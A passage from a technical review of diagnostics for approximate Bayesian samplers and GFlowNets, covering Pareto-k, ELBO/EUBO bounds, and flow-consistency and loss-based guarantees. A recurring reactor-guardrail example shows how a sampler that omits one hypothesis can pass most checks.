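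### Fitting a curve to the largest weights

The ESS is least reliable when the sampler is worst. A hypothesis that the sampler produces far too rarely has a huge weight, but a short run may miss it, which makes the calculated ESS too high. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) use the large weights observed in a run to estimate how common even larger ones are.

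1. Draw $S$ hypotheses and compute their weights.
2. Take the $M$ largest weights, where $M$ is $S/5$ or $3\sqrt{S}$, whichever is smaller. With 4,000 draws, $M$ is 189.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these $M$ weights.
4. Read off the curve's shape, $k$, and replace the $M$ weights with evenly spaced values from the curve, none of them larger than the largest original weight.

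For weights $y$ above a cutoff $u$, and with a scale $\sigma$, the curve is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 + k\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-\frac{1}{k}-1}$$

Far out in the tail, the chance of a weight above $y$ is proportional to $y^{-1/k}$. If $k$ is 0.5, weights above $2y$ are a quarter as common as weights above $y$. If $k$ is 1, they are half as common, so a single draw can easily outweigh all the others.

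For a positive $k$, the average of $w^a$ is finite when $a$ is below $1/k$ and infinite when it is above. The weights therefore have a finite variance if $k$ is below 0.5, and a finite mean if it is below 1. The true mean is always finite, because it can't exceed the evidence. The estimated $k$ can still be above 1, which means that in a run of this length the average behaves as if it would never converge.

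Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, relate $k$ to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For a posterior $p$ and a sampler's distribution $q$, the divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \int p(h)^{\alpha}\, q(h)^{1-\alpha}\, dh$$

The true $k$ is the smallest value such that the divergence of order $1/k'$ is finite for every $k' > k$. For example, suppose both distributions are normal with the same mean, and the sampler's standard deviation is a fraction $s$ of the correct one. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is finite only if $\alpha < 1/(1-s^2)$, so $k = 1 - s^2$. A sampler with half the correct standard deviation has a $k$ of 0.75. A sampler that is too wide has a $k$ of zero or less, because its weights have an upper limit.

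### When is k too high?

Yao and colleagues treat a sampler's draws as close to the exact posterior when $k$ is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.7, they consider the draws imperfect but usable and recommend reweighting them. Above 0.7, they advise improving the approximation or switching to Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The 0.7 limit comes from the number of draws that reweighting requires. Vehtari and colleagues estimate that number as roughly

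$$S = 10^{1/(1-k)}$$

This comes to 100 draws for a $k$ of 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7, 100,000 for 0.8 and ten billion for 0.9. At 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws, compared with four times as many for ordinary averages. Above 0.7, bias becomes the main source of error, and the usual estimates of uncertainty no longer work.

The 2017 version of the paper, by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, used the 0.7 limit for any number of draws. The 2024 version lowers it for small samples, to $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, where $S$ is the number of draws. The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000, and it reaches 0.7 at about 2,000.

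The estimate of $k$ can be more useful than the mathematical properties of the weights. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' examples, the target is a normal distribution in many dimensions, and the sampler uses a distribution with heavier tails. The weights have an upper limit, so in theory their variance is finite and the average should eventually converge. But in 1,024 dimensions the limit is about $2 \times 10^{77}$, and no feasible run comes near it. By 128 dimensions, only a few of 10,000 draws had appreciable weight. The estimated $k$ rose above 0.7 as the number of dimensions grew, correctly indicating that the average was unreliable.

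### Does k measure the sampler's accuracy?

Yao and colleagues tested $k$ on automatic differentiation variational inference, the fast approximation that failed SBC on a simple regression. They used a regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations. $k$ was 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the software's default rule, which stopped the optimisation much earlier, so the high value was a sign of a fault that more computation could fix.

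In a second experiment, they made the input variables of a logistic regression increasingly correlated. This made the approximation worse, but its predictions for new data improved because the prediction task became easier. An operator who checked only the predictions would have wrongly concluded that the approximation had improved. The difference between the approximate and exact posteriors' predictive scores grew sharply at a $k$ of around 0.7, in line with the recommended limit.

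In the eight-schools model, $k$ was 1.00 for the centred version, which has a funnel-shaped posterior, and 0.64 for the non-centred version. A last experiment used 7,129 genetic measurements from each of 72 samples to classify leukaemia. The approximation took minutes instead of hours, but its $k$ was 9.8, and it had missed one of two peaks in the distribution of at least one parameter.

These results support using a high $k$ as a warning, but a low $k$ is weaker evidence that the sampler is accurate. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2020), Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues fitted two approximations to the non-centred eight-schools model, one with heavier tails than the other, and measured the errors against a long Markov chain run.

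| | Lighter tails | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Error in means | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Error in standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Error in means after reweighting | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Error in standard deviations after reweighting | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The approximation with the lower $k$ was less accurate before reweighting and slightly more accurate afterwards. In another regression, an approximation with a $k$ of 0.34 missed a strong correlation between two parameters, and reweighting removed most of that error. Huggins and colleagues conclude that $k$ indicates whether the draws are suitable for reweighting, but not whether they are accurate without it. This matches the normal example, in which a sampler that is far too wide still has a low $k$. A guardrail that checks $k$ should therefore estimate harm from the reweighted draws.

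Some estimates can be accurate even when $k$ is high. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024) estimated the distances to 157 exploding stars from their changing brightness. They calculated $k$ from 5,000 draws for each star and compared the distance estimates with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo. The differences showed no apparent relation to $k$, and the team judged $k$ ineffective for checking the distances.

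Their finding is less damaging than it sounds, because $k$ applies to all 28 of the model's parameters together, and an approximation can get the distance right while making mistakes elsewhere. Vehtari and colleagues suggest also calculating $k$ for the product of the weight and the quantity of interest. For a guardrail, that quantity would be the probability of harm, and the result would help show whether a few rarely sampled hypotheses dominate the estimate.

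### Equal weights can hide an omission

The sampler that never produces C gives A a probability of 0.625 and B 0.375. The weights are

$$w(A) = \frac{0.030}{0.625} = 0.048, \qquad w(B) = \frac{0.018}{0.375} = 0.048$$

Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 100 per cent and reweighting changes nothing. The average harm stays at 0.014, and the guardrail allows the heating. The true $k$ is zero, which gives no warning that a fifth of the posterior is missing. This sampler has a higher ESS than the one that ignores the readings, which has an ESS of 90 per cent, even though reweighting can fully correct that sampler's errors.

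Yao and colleagues show the limits of their own test with a similar example, a posterior with two well-separated normal peaks that contain 80 and 20 per cent of the probability. A single normal curve fitted to either peak has nearly constant weights, so $k$ is zero. They point out that any measure based only on the sampler's draws has the same limitation. In practice, they expect that missing a peak in one parameter will usually cause a large mismatch in the joint distribution, as in the leukaemia data. That is plausible for a simple curve fitted to a complicated posterior, but a flexible network might describe A and B perfectly and still leave out C.

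Huggins and colleagues use the weights to bound the distance between the sampler's distribution and the posterior, and the bound is tighter when the weights are more equal. The distance calculated from A and B alone would be zero. Their error bounds don't solve this problem because the proof assumes that the sampler gives some probability to everything the posterior allows, which this sampler doesn't do.

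A sampler that produces C very rarely can cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.001 and keeps A and B in the right proportion. C's weight is then 0.012/0.001 = 12, about 250 times that of A or B. Over many draws, the ESS would settle at about 2.5 per cent. But a run of 500 draws has a 61 per cent chance ($0.999^{500}$) of missing C. In that case, all the weights are equal and the calculated ESS is 100 per cent.

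If C appears once in the 500 draws, the calculated ESS drops to about 1.8 per cent, and reweighting gives C a third of the total weight instead of the correct fifth. The estimated harm rises to 0.31, and the guardrail blocks the action. Whether the guardrail blocks the action therefore depends on whether C happens to be drawn. The operator would need about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of drawing C at least once, and about three million if the sampler gave C a probability of one in a million.

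Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that with a discrete distribution, the weights can look harmless in most runs even though the true tail is heavy. They call such examples artificial and report that, except in very small samples, they have not seen the problem in their own simulations and applications. Their examples mostly involve continuous parameters, where moderately large weights tend to warn of larger ones. A guardrail may have to choose between separate explanations, such as a clean reactor and a contaminated one, with no intermediate hypotheses to provide that warning.

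### A trace in the evidence

One number does change when the sampler omits C. The average weight is an estimate of the evidence, because averaging over the sampler's draws cancels $q$ and leaves the sum of prior times likelihood. That sum covers only the set $S$ of hypotheses that the sampler can produce:

$$\sum_{h \in S} q(h \mid D)\, w(h) = \sum_{h \in S} P(h)\,P(D \mid h) = P(D)\,P(S \mid D)$$

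For the sampler without C, the average is 0.048 instead of 0.06. The ratio, 0.8, is the share of the posterior that the sampler covers.

To notice the shortfall, the operator needs an estimate of the evidence from a method that doesn't also omit C. In the reactor example, averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior gives 0.06, and about 30 draws would usually be enough to distinguish this from 0.048. In a realistic problem, almost every draw from the prior fits the data so badly that this average would take far too long.

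The shortfall is also only as large as the posterior probability of the missing hypothesis. If that probability were 1 per cent, the average weight would be just 1 per cent too low, however much harm the hypothesis predicted.

### Averages over exact posterior draws

An operator with draws from the exact posterior could also calculate their importance weights, and about a fifth of those draws would be C. *Forward measures* average over exact posterior draws, and *reverse measures* average over the sampler's draws.

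The two best-known examples average the logarithm of the weights. Over the sampler's draws, the result is the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), which never exceeds the logarithm of the evidence. Over exact draws, it is the *evidence upper bound* (EUBO), which is never below it. The differences are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\log P(D) - \text{ELBO} = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \text{EUBO} - \log P(D) = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

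The table shows both for the reactor as the sampler produces C less and less often while keeping A and B in the right proportion.

| Sampler's probability of C | Reverse: log evidence minus ELBO | Forward: EUBO minus log evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (exact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 0.000001 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| 0 | 0.22 | Infinite |

The reverse gap can't exceed 0.22, however rarely the sampler produces C, while the forward gap has no upper limit. Many training methods maximise the ELBO, so they penalise a sampler only slightly for dropping C altogether.

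The ESS also has a forward version, which estimates the same long-run value from exact draws. About 100 of 500 exact draws are C, so when the sampler gives C a probability of 0.001, the forward ESS is close to the correct value of 2.5 per cent. If the sampler never produces C, the forward ESS is zero.

In *Beyond ELBOs*, Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of measure on a range of samplers. One target was a mixture of 40 equally likely normal peaks in 50 dimensions, with a log evidence of zero. The simplest method fitted a single normal distribution and got an ELBO of −3.69 and an EUBO of 164. The ELBO is almost exactly $-\log 40$, the value for a sampler that reproduces one peak perfectly and misses the other 39.

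This single curve had a higher ELBO than a sampler that gradually turns random noise into draws. That sampler's ELBO was −13.3, although it had found the peaks according to a separate score based on a known list of them. Choosing between the two by ELBO would have favored the curve, which missed nearly all the peaks.

The sampler that starts from noise also had a worse EUBO than the single curve, 292 against 164. But for such samplers, researchers can usually compute only the probability of a whole path from noise to draw, not the total probability of all the paths that end at the same draw. Using paths loosens the bound, so Blessing and colleagues warn against comparing EUBOs between different kinds of sampler. They had no exact draws for their seven problems with real data, so they could report only reverse measures such as the ELBO.

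Newer samplers can still lose peaks in this way. In *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) tested networks on 64-dimensional Manywell, an artificial distribution with a huge number of peaks. A network trained only on its own draws had the best ELBO, 321.9, but its EUBO was 2,026.

The team's own method had a slightly lower ELBO, 320.3, and an EUBO of 336.5. The best bounds place the log evidence between about 322 and 337, so the first network's EUBO was far too high even though its ELBO was close to the true value. The better result came from adding a separate search for unfamiliar regions, much like the exploratory generator that Bengio proposes. Kim and colleagues attribute the lost peaks mainly to the network's reliance on its earliest training samples, so they periodically reset the network.

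### One exact draw from each simulation

Exact posterior draws are rarely available for real data, but for simulated data the true hypothesis counts as one. Domke (2021), in *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference*, uses this draw to calculate a measure that is forward and reverse at once. Each replication starts as in SBC, with a true hypothesis $h_0$ from the prior and data $D$ simulated from it. The tester then takes a single draw $h_1$ from the sampler and computes

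$$d = \log w(h_0) - \log w(h_1)$$

On average, the first logarithm is too high by the forward divergence and the second is too low by the reverse divergence. The unknown evidence cancels when the tester subtracts the second from the first, so the average of $d$ equals the sum of the two divergences, averaged over simulated data sets.

For an exact sampler, all the weights on a data set are equal, so $d$ is zero in every replication. If a sampler never produces C, $w(C)$ is infinite, so a single replication with C as the truth is enough to reveal the omission. If C has a prior weight of 0.001, detecting the omission this way takes about 3,000 replications, compared with about 90,000 for SBC with 99 draws per replication.

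If the sampler gives C a probability of 0.001 on the plant's readings, $d$ is about 5.5 whenever C is true and the sampler draws a different hypothesis. Otherwise, $d$ is nearly always close to zero. Its average for those readings is 1.1.

Domke also extends the method to reweighted draws. The tester compares the average weight of a group containing the truth and $M-1$ sampler draws with the average weight of $M$ sampler draws. The difference between the logarithms of these two averages, averaged over simulations, is an upper bound on the error that remains after reweighting.

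The method requires the probability that the sampler assigns to a hypothesis it did not choose, and some networks can't provide this. If a network can build the same hypothesis by several routes, the tester can use the probabilities of individual routes, but the result is then only an upper bound on the error. Like SBC, the method can also miss a fault that affects only data similar to the observed data.

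### Approaching the evidence from both sides

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, use the exact draw in another way, by estimating the evidence from below and from above. The lower estimate comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves from the prior to the posterior in small steps. Each intermediate distribution is proportional to

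$$P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ rises from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. The run starts with a draw from the prior and a weight of 1. Each time $\beta$ rises by a small amount $\Delta$, the program multiplies the weight by $P(D \mid h)^{\Delta}$ and then moves $h$ by a Markov chain step suited to the new distribution.

The final weight equals the evidence on average, but its logarithm tends to be lower than the true log evidence. The chance that the logarithm is too high by more than $b$ is below $e^{-b}$. For the upper estimate, the program starts from the exact posterior draw and runs the steps backwards to the prior. The final weight then equals one divided by the evidence on average, so the negative of its logarithm tends to be too high.

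In the reactor example with a single step, the lower estimate is the average log likelihood over the prior, which corresponds to an evidence of 0.058. The upper estimate is the average log likelihood over the exact posterior, which corresponds to 0.063. The true value, 0.06, lies between them, while the 0.048 from the sampler without C is below both. The two estimates move closer together with more steps. Grosse and colleagues prove that the average gap between the logarithms of the two estimates is at least the sum of the forward and reverse divergences of the annealed sampler's final draws.

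This gap measures the accuracy of annealed importance sampling and related methods, but not of a separately trained network. It is rigorous only for simulated data, because the backward run needs an exact posterior draw. For real data, Grosse and colleagues suggest estimating the model's general settings from the observations, simulating similar data with those settings, and checking that the algorithm behaves similarly on both. However, if the estimated settings already rule out contamination, the simulated data will never come from C, a weakness that posterior SBC shares.

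The forward run needs no exact draw, so an operator can use it on the plant's actual readings. If its estimate of the evidence is well above the sampler's average weight, the sampler has probably missed something. For a sampler that covers only 1 per cent of the posterior, the logarithms of these two values can differ by 4.6, and a single run has a less than 1 per cent chance of overestimating the log evidence by that much. When only C is missing, the difference is 0.22, which a single run could easily produce by chance, so the operator would have to average many runs. The runs would also have to reach C often enough, which is more likely if they start from the prior than from the sampler's own draws.

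## How do learned samplers perform where the exact posterior is known?

If a problem has few enough hypotheses, a tester can list them all, compute the exact posterior and compare it with the sampler's probabilities. An omission can't escape this test, because C is on the list whether or not the sampler ever produces it. The usual measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

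$$\text{TV}(q, P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h \left|\,q(h \mid D) - P(h \mid D)\,\right|$$

For the sampler that never produces C, the differences are 0.125 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.2 for C. Half their sum is 0.2, which is C's entire posterior probability. Some papers report the full sum, called the L1 error, which can be as high as 2.

A small total variation distance keeps the averaging rule's error small, because the error in the average harm is at most the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest harm. Here that bound is 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.178, and the actual error is 0.177. A small distance is less reassuring for the credible-set rule, which may have to block an action because of a single hypothesis with a posterior of 0.001. A sampler that omits only that hypothesis has a distance of just 0.001, but the rule could then fail to block the action.

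### How a GFlowNet learns a posterior

Many of these comparisons use generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build each hypothesis in steps. For the reactor, the first step might select "clean" or "contaminated", and if it selects "clean", a second step might select chemistry A or B. The *forward policy* gives the network's probability for each choice.

The theory treats probability like water flowing through pipes. The amount reaching each hypothesis should equal its prior times its likelihood, which is 0.030 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.012 for C. The total inflow should therefore be 0.06, the evidence, with 0.048 going to "clean" and 0.012 to "contaminated". A correct forward policy chooses "clean" with probability 0.8 and then A with probability 0.625.

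In larger problems, several routes often lead to the same hypothesis. The *backward policy* divides a hypothesis's flow among them. For each finished or half-built hypothesis, it gives the probability of each possible previous step. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a training loss that uses both policies. For a route from the start $s_0$ to a finished hypothesis $s_n = h$, the loss is

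$$\left(\log \frac{Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{P(h)\,P(D \mid h) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

Here $P_F$ is the forward policy, $P_B$ is the backward policy and $Z$ is the network's estimate of the evidence. The loss is zero when the flow the network sends along a route equals the flow that should arrive by that route. Two older losses, flow matching and detailed balance, make similar comparisons at single points or steps. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the trajectory balance loss is zero on every route, the network produces each hypothesis with exactly its posterior probability.

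The proof requires the loss to be zero on every route. Suppose the network always chooses "clean" and sets $Z$ to 0.048. Each hypothesis in this example has only one route, so the backward probabilities are all 1. The flow to A is 0.048 × 0.625 = 0.030 and the flow to B is 0.048 × 0.375 = 0.018. Both are correct, so the loss on these routes is zero. The loss on the route to C is infinite, but a network trained only on routes it generates never samples that route. Trainers often add some random steps, and here a random first step would soon reach C. A hypothesis many unlikely steps away is much harder to reach by chance.

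### Problems small enough to list

The standard test problem closest to a guardrail's task is learning the structure of a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Tristan Deleu and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to produce these diagrams in proportion to their posterior probability. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) explains that each diagram starts with no arrows and gains one at a time, never forming a loop, and that its score is the prior times the likelihood.

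*Generative Flow Networks* (2025), Deleu's thesis, uses five variables because they allow only 29,281 directed acyclic graphs, while six allow 3.8 million and nine allow about $10^{15}$. It generates data from a random graph and computes the exact posterior over all 29,281. The 2022 paper reports that the GFlowNet learned an accurate approximation of the exact posterior on small graphs.

*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) notes that observations alone can't distinguish diagrams that imply the same pattern of dependence. A sampler that lost one of these diagrams could still fit the data perfectly, but comparing its samples with the full list of diagrams would reveal the loss.

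Other common test problems use an artificial score in place of a posterior.

| Object to build | Number of possible objects |
|---|---|
| Position on a 12 × 12 grid | 144 |
| Position on a four-dimensional grid, 8 positions per side | 4,096 |
| Sequence of up to 12 symbols from an alphabet of 4 | 22 million |
| Set of 16 items out of 32 | 601 million |

Whitammer and colleagues tested three training losses on two grids with 4,096 positions each, one with four dimensions and one with two. The score is high near the corners of each grid and low in between, so the network has to cross a wide low-scoring region to find a new peak. All three losses reached the same low error, although flow matching tended to take longer.

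### How far one wrong step spreads

An error at a single step affects every hypothesis that the network can still reach from there. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025), da Silva, Alves and colleagues calculated the effect on the total variation distance. They started with a perfect network whose total flow was $F$, added an extra flow $\delta$ at one step and let it spread over the set $S$ of hypotheses reachable from that step. The result is

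$$\frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\,\bigl(1 - P(S \mid D)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{TV} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{F+\delta}\,\Bigl(1 - \min_{h \in S} P(h \mid D)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the network sends an extra 0.06 towards "clean", which doubles the total flow. The fraction is then one half. A and B have a combined posterior of 0.8, of which B has 0.3, so the distance lies between 0.1 and 0.35. It is 0.1 if the extra flow divides correctly between A and B, which halves C's probability, and 0.35 if all of it goes to B. As $\delta$ grows, the lower bound approaches 0.2, the distance for a sampler that never produces C.

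Early steps usually carry more flow, so the same percentage error has a larger effect there. If the first step has ten equally probable branches and the network doubles the flow into one of them, the distance is at least 0.08. Doubling the flow into a single hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.001 produces a distance of only 0.001.

The team also tried weighting the steps differently in the detailed balance loss. The version they chose puts more weight on late steps, which are closest to the score that the network learns from. It reached the right distribution faster than the ordinary loss on sets and on family trees of seven species, and about as fast on sequences and the 12 × 12 grid.

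### Answers a network cannot represent

Some errors remain however long the network trains. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. If every node has the same number of neighbours and no other distinguishing feature, all the representations are identical, so the network gives every possible new connection the same probability.

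To demonstrate this, da Silva and colleagues took graphs of eight nodes in which each node was connected to three others. Adding one connection in either of two places produced different graphs, and they gave one a score of 0.1 and the other 0.9. The standard network had to give each a probability of 0.5, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. They call this an L1 error, but the absolute differences add up to 0.8, so 0.4 is the total variation distance.

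A modified network, which also examined the graph that each possible step would produce, learned the right probabilities. The extra computation grows with the number of possible steps. The team also proved that ordinary graph networks have no such limit when every object is a tree that the network builds one connection at a time.

Unlike an omission, this fault is visible in the training loss. If the network trains on its own draws, the best value it can learn for $Z$ is 0.6, which sends a flow of 0.3 to each graph. That is three times the right amount for one graph and a third of the right amount for the other. The trajectory balance loss on both routes is $(\log 3)^2$, or about 1.2, and more training can't reduce it.

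### Scores that favour the wrong sampler

Most problems of practical interest have too many possible outcomes to list, so researchers often judge GFlowNets by easier measures. The sampler that never produces C gets a perfect result on several of these. One is the rank correlation between the sampler's probabilities and the scores, which is 1 because both rank A first, B second and C last. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) warns that this correlation can be perfect even when the probabilities are wrong.

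They preferred test problems where every possible object could be listed, because they could then compare the mean score of the network's draws with the correct mean. This comparison works well for detecting networks that produce low-scoring objects too often. Their networks had this fault, so their mean scores started well below the correct mean and approached it very slowly or never reached it, even after tens of thousands of training rounds.

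Researchers also measure a sampler's "accuracy" as its mean score divided by the exact posterior's mean score, capped at 100 per cent. The cap hides errors that raise the sampler's mean above the exact posterior's. For the reactor, the exact posterior's mean score is 0.5 × 0.030 + 0.3 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.0228. The sampler that never produces C has a mean of 0.0255, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. A sampler that produced only A would also get 100 per cent.

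da Silva and colleagues showed that this happens with real networks. They tested two variants, called FL and LED, that give the network hints about the score before an object is complete. In the versions tested, the final flow did not have to match the score. The team proved that such a network can bring its loss to zero and still produce objects in the wrong proportions, because an arbitrary factor multiplies each score.

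| Task | FL without the constraint | LED without the constraint | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Sets with repeated items | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| DNA sequences | Not tested | 100% | 97.0% |

Of the three methods, only trajectory balance learned the right distribution, but it had the lowest accuracy in every task. The faulty variants also found more high-scoring objects during training, which is another common measure of success.

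The missing constraint was a mistake that had already affected published work, and researchers have little reason to look for a mistake that improves the scores. LED's main author confirmed to the team that the code for the original experiment on sets, which came from an earlier project, lacked the constraint.

### Comparing small subsets

Da Silva and colleagues proposed a better measure, *flow consistency in subgraphs* (FCS). The tester picks a small random subset of the hypotheses, rescales the exact probabilities and the sampled probabilities so that each group sums to one within the subset, and computes the total variation distance between the two distributions. FCS is the average of this distance over many subsets. The table shows the calculation for pairs in the reactor example.

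| Pair | Exact posterior, rescaled | Sampler without C, rescaled | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.714 and 0.286 | 1 and 0 | 0.29 |
| B and C | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 | 0.40 |

If all three pairs are equally likely, FCS is 0.23, close to the full distance of 0.2. The evidence cancels in the rescaling, so the tester needs only each member's prior times its likelihood and the probability that the sampler produces it. If a hypothesis has too many routes to add up, the tester can estimate that probability from a sample of routes drawn with the backward policy.

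In the experiments, the rank correlation between FCS and the true distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute. It also identified the faulty FL and LED variants as inaccurate. FCS is provably zero only for an exact sampler, as long as every subset of the chosen size could be picked.

Forming the subsets from the sampler's own output violates that condition. The only pair is then A and B, and FCS is zero. Checking that the importance weights are equal would also miss C, since the distance within a subset is zero exactly when all its members have the same weight. In da Silva and colleagues' implementation, the subsets come from batches of objects produced by a fixed policy, so the result depends on how widely that policy explores.

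Picking subsets uniformly at random from the full list removes this blind spot, but the test may then need very many subsets. Each subset of 128 has only a 0.4 per cent chance of including a particular diagram out of the 29,281. With the 32 subsets that the team used for sets, the chance that at least one includes it is about 13 per cent.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the true distance, based on a measured FCS. One term of the bound is the largest error in any subset's total probability, multiplied by the number of hypotheses and divided by twice the subset size. If a sampler omitted one diagram with a posterior of 0.2, this term would be at least 23, although the distance can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only when the sampler is very accurate.

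### When does a low training loss mean a good sampler?

Training loss is the one measure that every trainer has. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved how it relates to the sampler's error. Write $\bar L$ for the average trajectory balance loss over the routes used in training. Their Theorem 3.2 then becomes

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, P) + \text{KL}(P \,\|\, q) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\kappa\,\bar L}$$

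The left-hand side is the sum of the reverse and forward divergences. The quantity $c$ is the sum, over all routes, of the absolute difference between the network's probability for a route and the correct one, and is at most 2. The correct probability is that of getting the route by drawing a hypothesis from the exact posterior and tracing a route back with the backward policy. The *coverage ratio* $\kappa$ is the largest ratio, over all routes, of a route's share of $c$ to its share of the training routes.

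For each route, the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities equals the logarithm inside the loss plus a constant that is the same for every route. The sum of the two divergences over routes weights each log ratio by the difference between the route's two probabilities. These differences add up to zero, so the constant drops out. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a bound in terms of the average squared logarithm, and the factor $\kappa$ converts that into an average over the training routes. Going from routes to hypotheses cannot increase the divergences.

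Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.001, keeps A and B in the right proportion to each other and sets $Z$ to 0.048. The loss is about 30 on the route to C and about a millionth on the other two. If the network trains on its own draws, the average loss is 0.03. C accounts for half of the total difference but a thousandth of the training routes, so $\kappa$ is 500. With $c$ = 0.398, the bound is 1.55, and the actual sum of the divergences is 1.10.

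If the network instead trained on C half the time, the average loss would be 15 and $\kappa$ would be 1, but the bound would still be 1.55. So an average loss of 0.03 with poor coverage is no better evidence of accuracy than an average loss of 15 with good coverage.

If training never visits C, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound is, in Hu and colleagues' words, "valid but vacuous". Even when $\kappa$ is finite, an operator can't calculate it without knowing the exact posterior. The theorem also uses the true average loss, but a short run can easily miss C, and the measured average would then be a millionth instead of 0.03.

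A second theorem covers networks whose training has stalled. It bounds the error using the remaining slope of the loss and a term for errors that small changes to the network's parameters can't correct. That term is zero for a lookup table, but not for the graph network stuck at 0.4. The theorem also requires good coverage, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions still need to be checked for neural networks.

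### Guarantees that need exact draws

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, avoid the coverage ratio by limiting the worst loss instead of the average. If the trajectory balance loss is at most $b^2$ on every route, the total variation distance is at most $1 - e^{-2b}$. For $b$ = 0.05, that is less than 0.1. Nobody can check every route in a large problem, so they also prove a version for samples. The tester draws $m$ routes that end at hypotheses from the exact posterior and $n$ routes from the network. If none has a loss above $b^2$, then with confidence $1 - 2\alpha$,

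$$\text{TV} \;\le\; e^{2b} - 1 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

With $b$ = 0.05 and 1,000 routes of each kind, the distance is at most 0.11 with 95 per cent confidence, however many hypotheses there are. The exact draws expose an omission, because about a fifth of them would be C and the loss on each of those would be very large.

Like forward measures, this guarantee depends on exact draws. When Lei and colleagues can't get them, they substitute the highest-scoring objects found so far, and the guarantee then applies only to those objects. For the sampler without C, these are A and B, and the test would correctly find the network accurate on both. The guarantee extends to the whole problem if the known objects contain nearly all of the total score, but a tester who has never seen C can't check that.

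Experiments on four-dimensional grids with 16 peaks show that coverage can fail badly as a problem grows. These experiments measured the L1 error from 100,000 draws.

| Training method | 16 positions per side | 32 positions per side |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 1.42 | 1.875 |
| Flow matching | 0.85 | 1.875 |
| Detailed balance | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Detailed balance, weighted | 1.88 | 1.93 |
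| Lei and colleagues' method | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Trajectory balance and flow matching had an error of 1.875 in all five runs on the larger grid. A network gets this error, 2 × 15/16, if it finds one of the 16 peaks and misses the other 15. The lowest errors are better than they look, because even an exact sampler would have an error of about 0.6 on this grid. The grid has 65,536 high-scoring positions, too many for 100,000 draws to cover evenly.

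The training curves would not have alerted an operator to the problem. Training was smoother on the larger grid than on the smaller one because the loss tends to jump when a network finds a new peak, and these networks stayed at the peak they had already found. A sampler that never leaves A and B would produce a smooth curve and a low loss.

### Which results carry over to large problems?

Failures on small problems carry over to larger ones more reliably than successes do. If code omits a constraint on a set of 16 items, it will also omit it on a larger set. If a network can't distinguish two ways of extending an eight-node graph, it will still fail to when that graph comes up in a larger problem. Testing on a fully listed posterior takes little compute and can find such faults before a large sampler is trained. Passing is weaker evidence, since a larger problem may require distinctions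 that the small one didn't.

A loss that finds every peak on one grid can miss most of them on another. On Whitammer and colleagues' four-dimensional grid with 8 positions per side, which also has 16 peaks, trajectory balance converged. With 32 positions per side, the low-scoring regions were wider and their scores lower, and the same loss found only one peak. The weighted loss from da Silva and colleagues performed about as well as the alternatives on a 12 × 12 grid but had the largest error on both of Lei and colleagues' grids. Differences in how the two teams implemented it may explain part of this.

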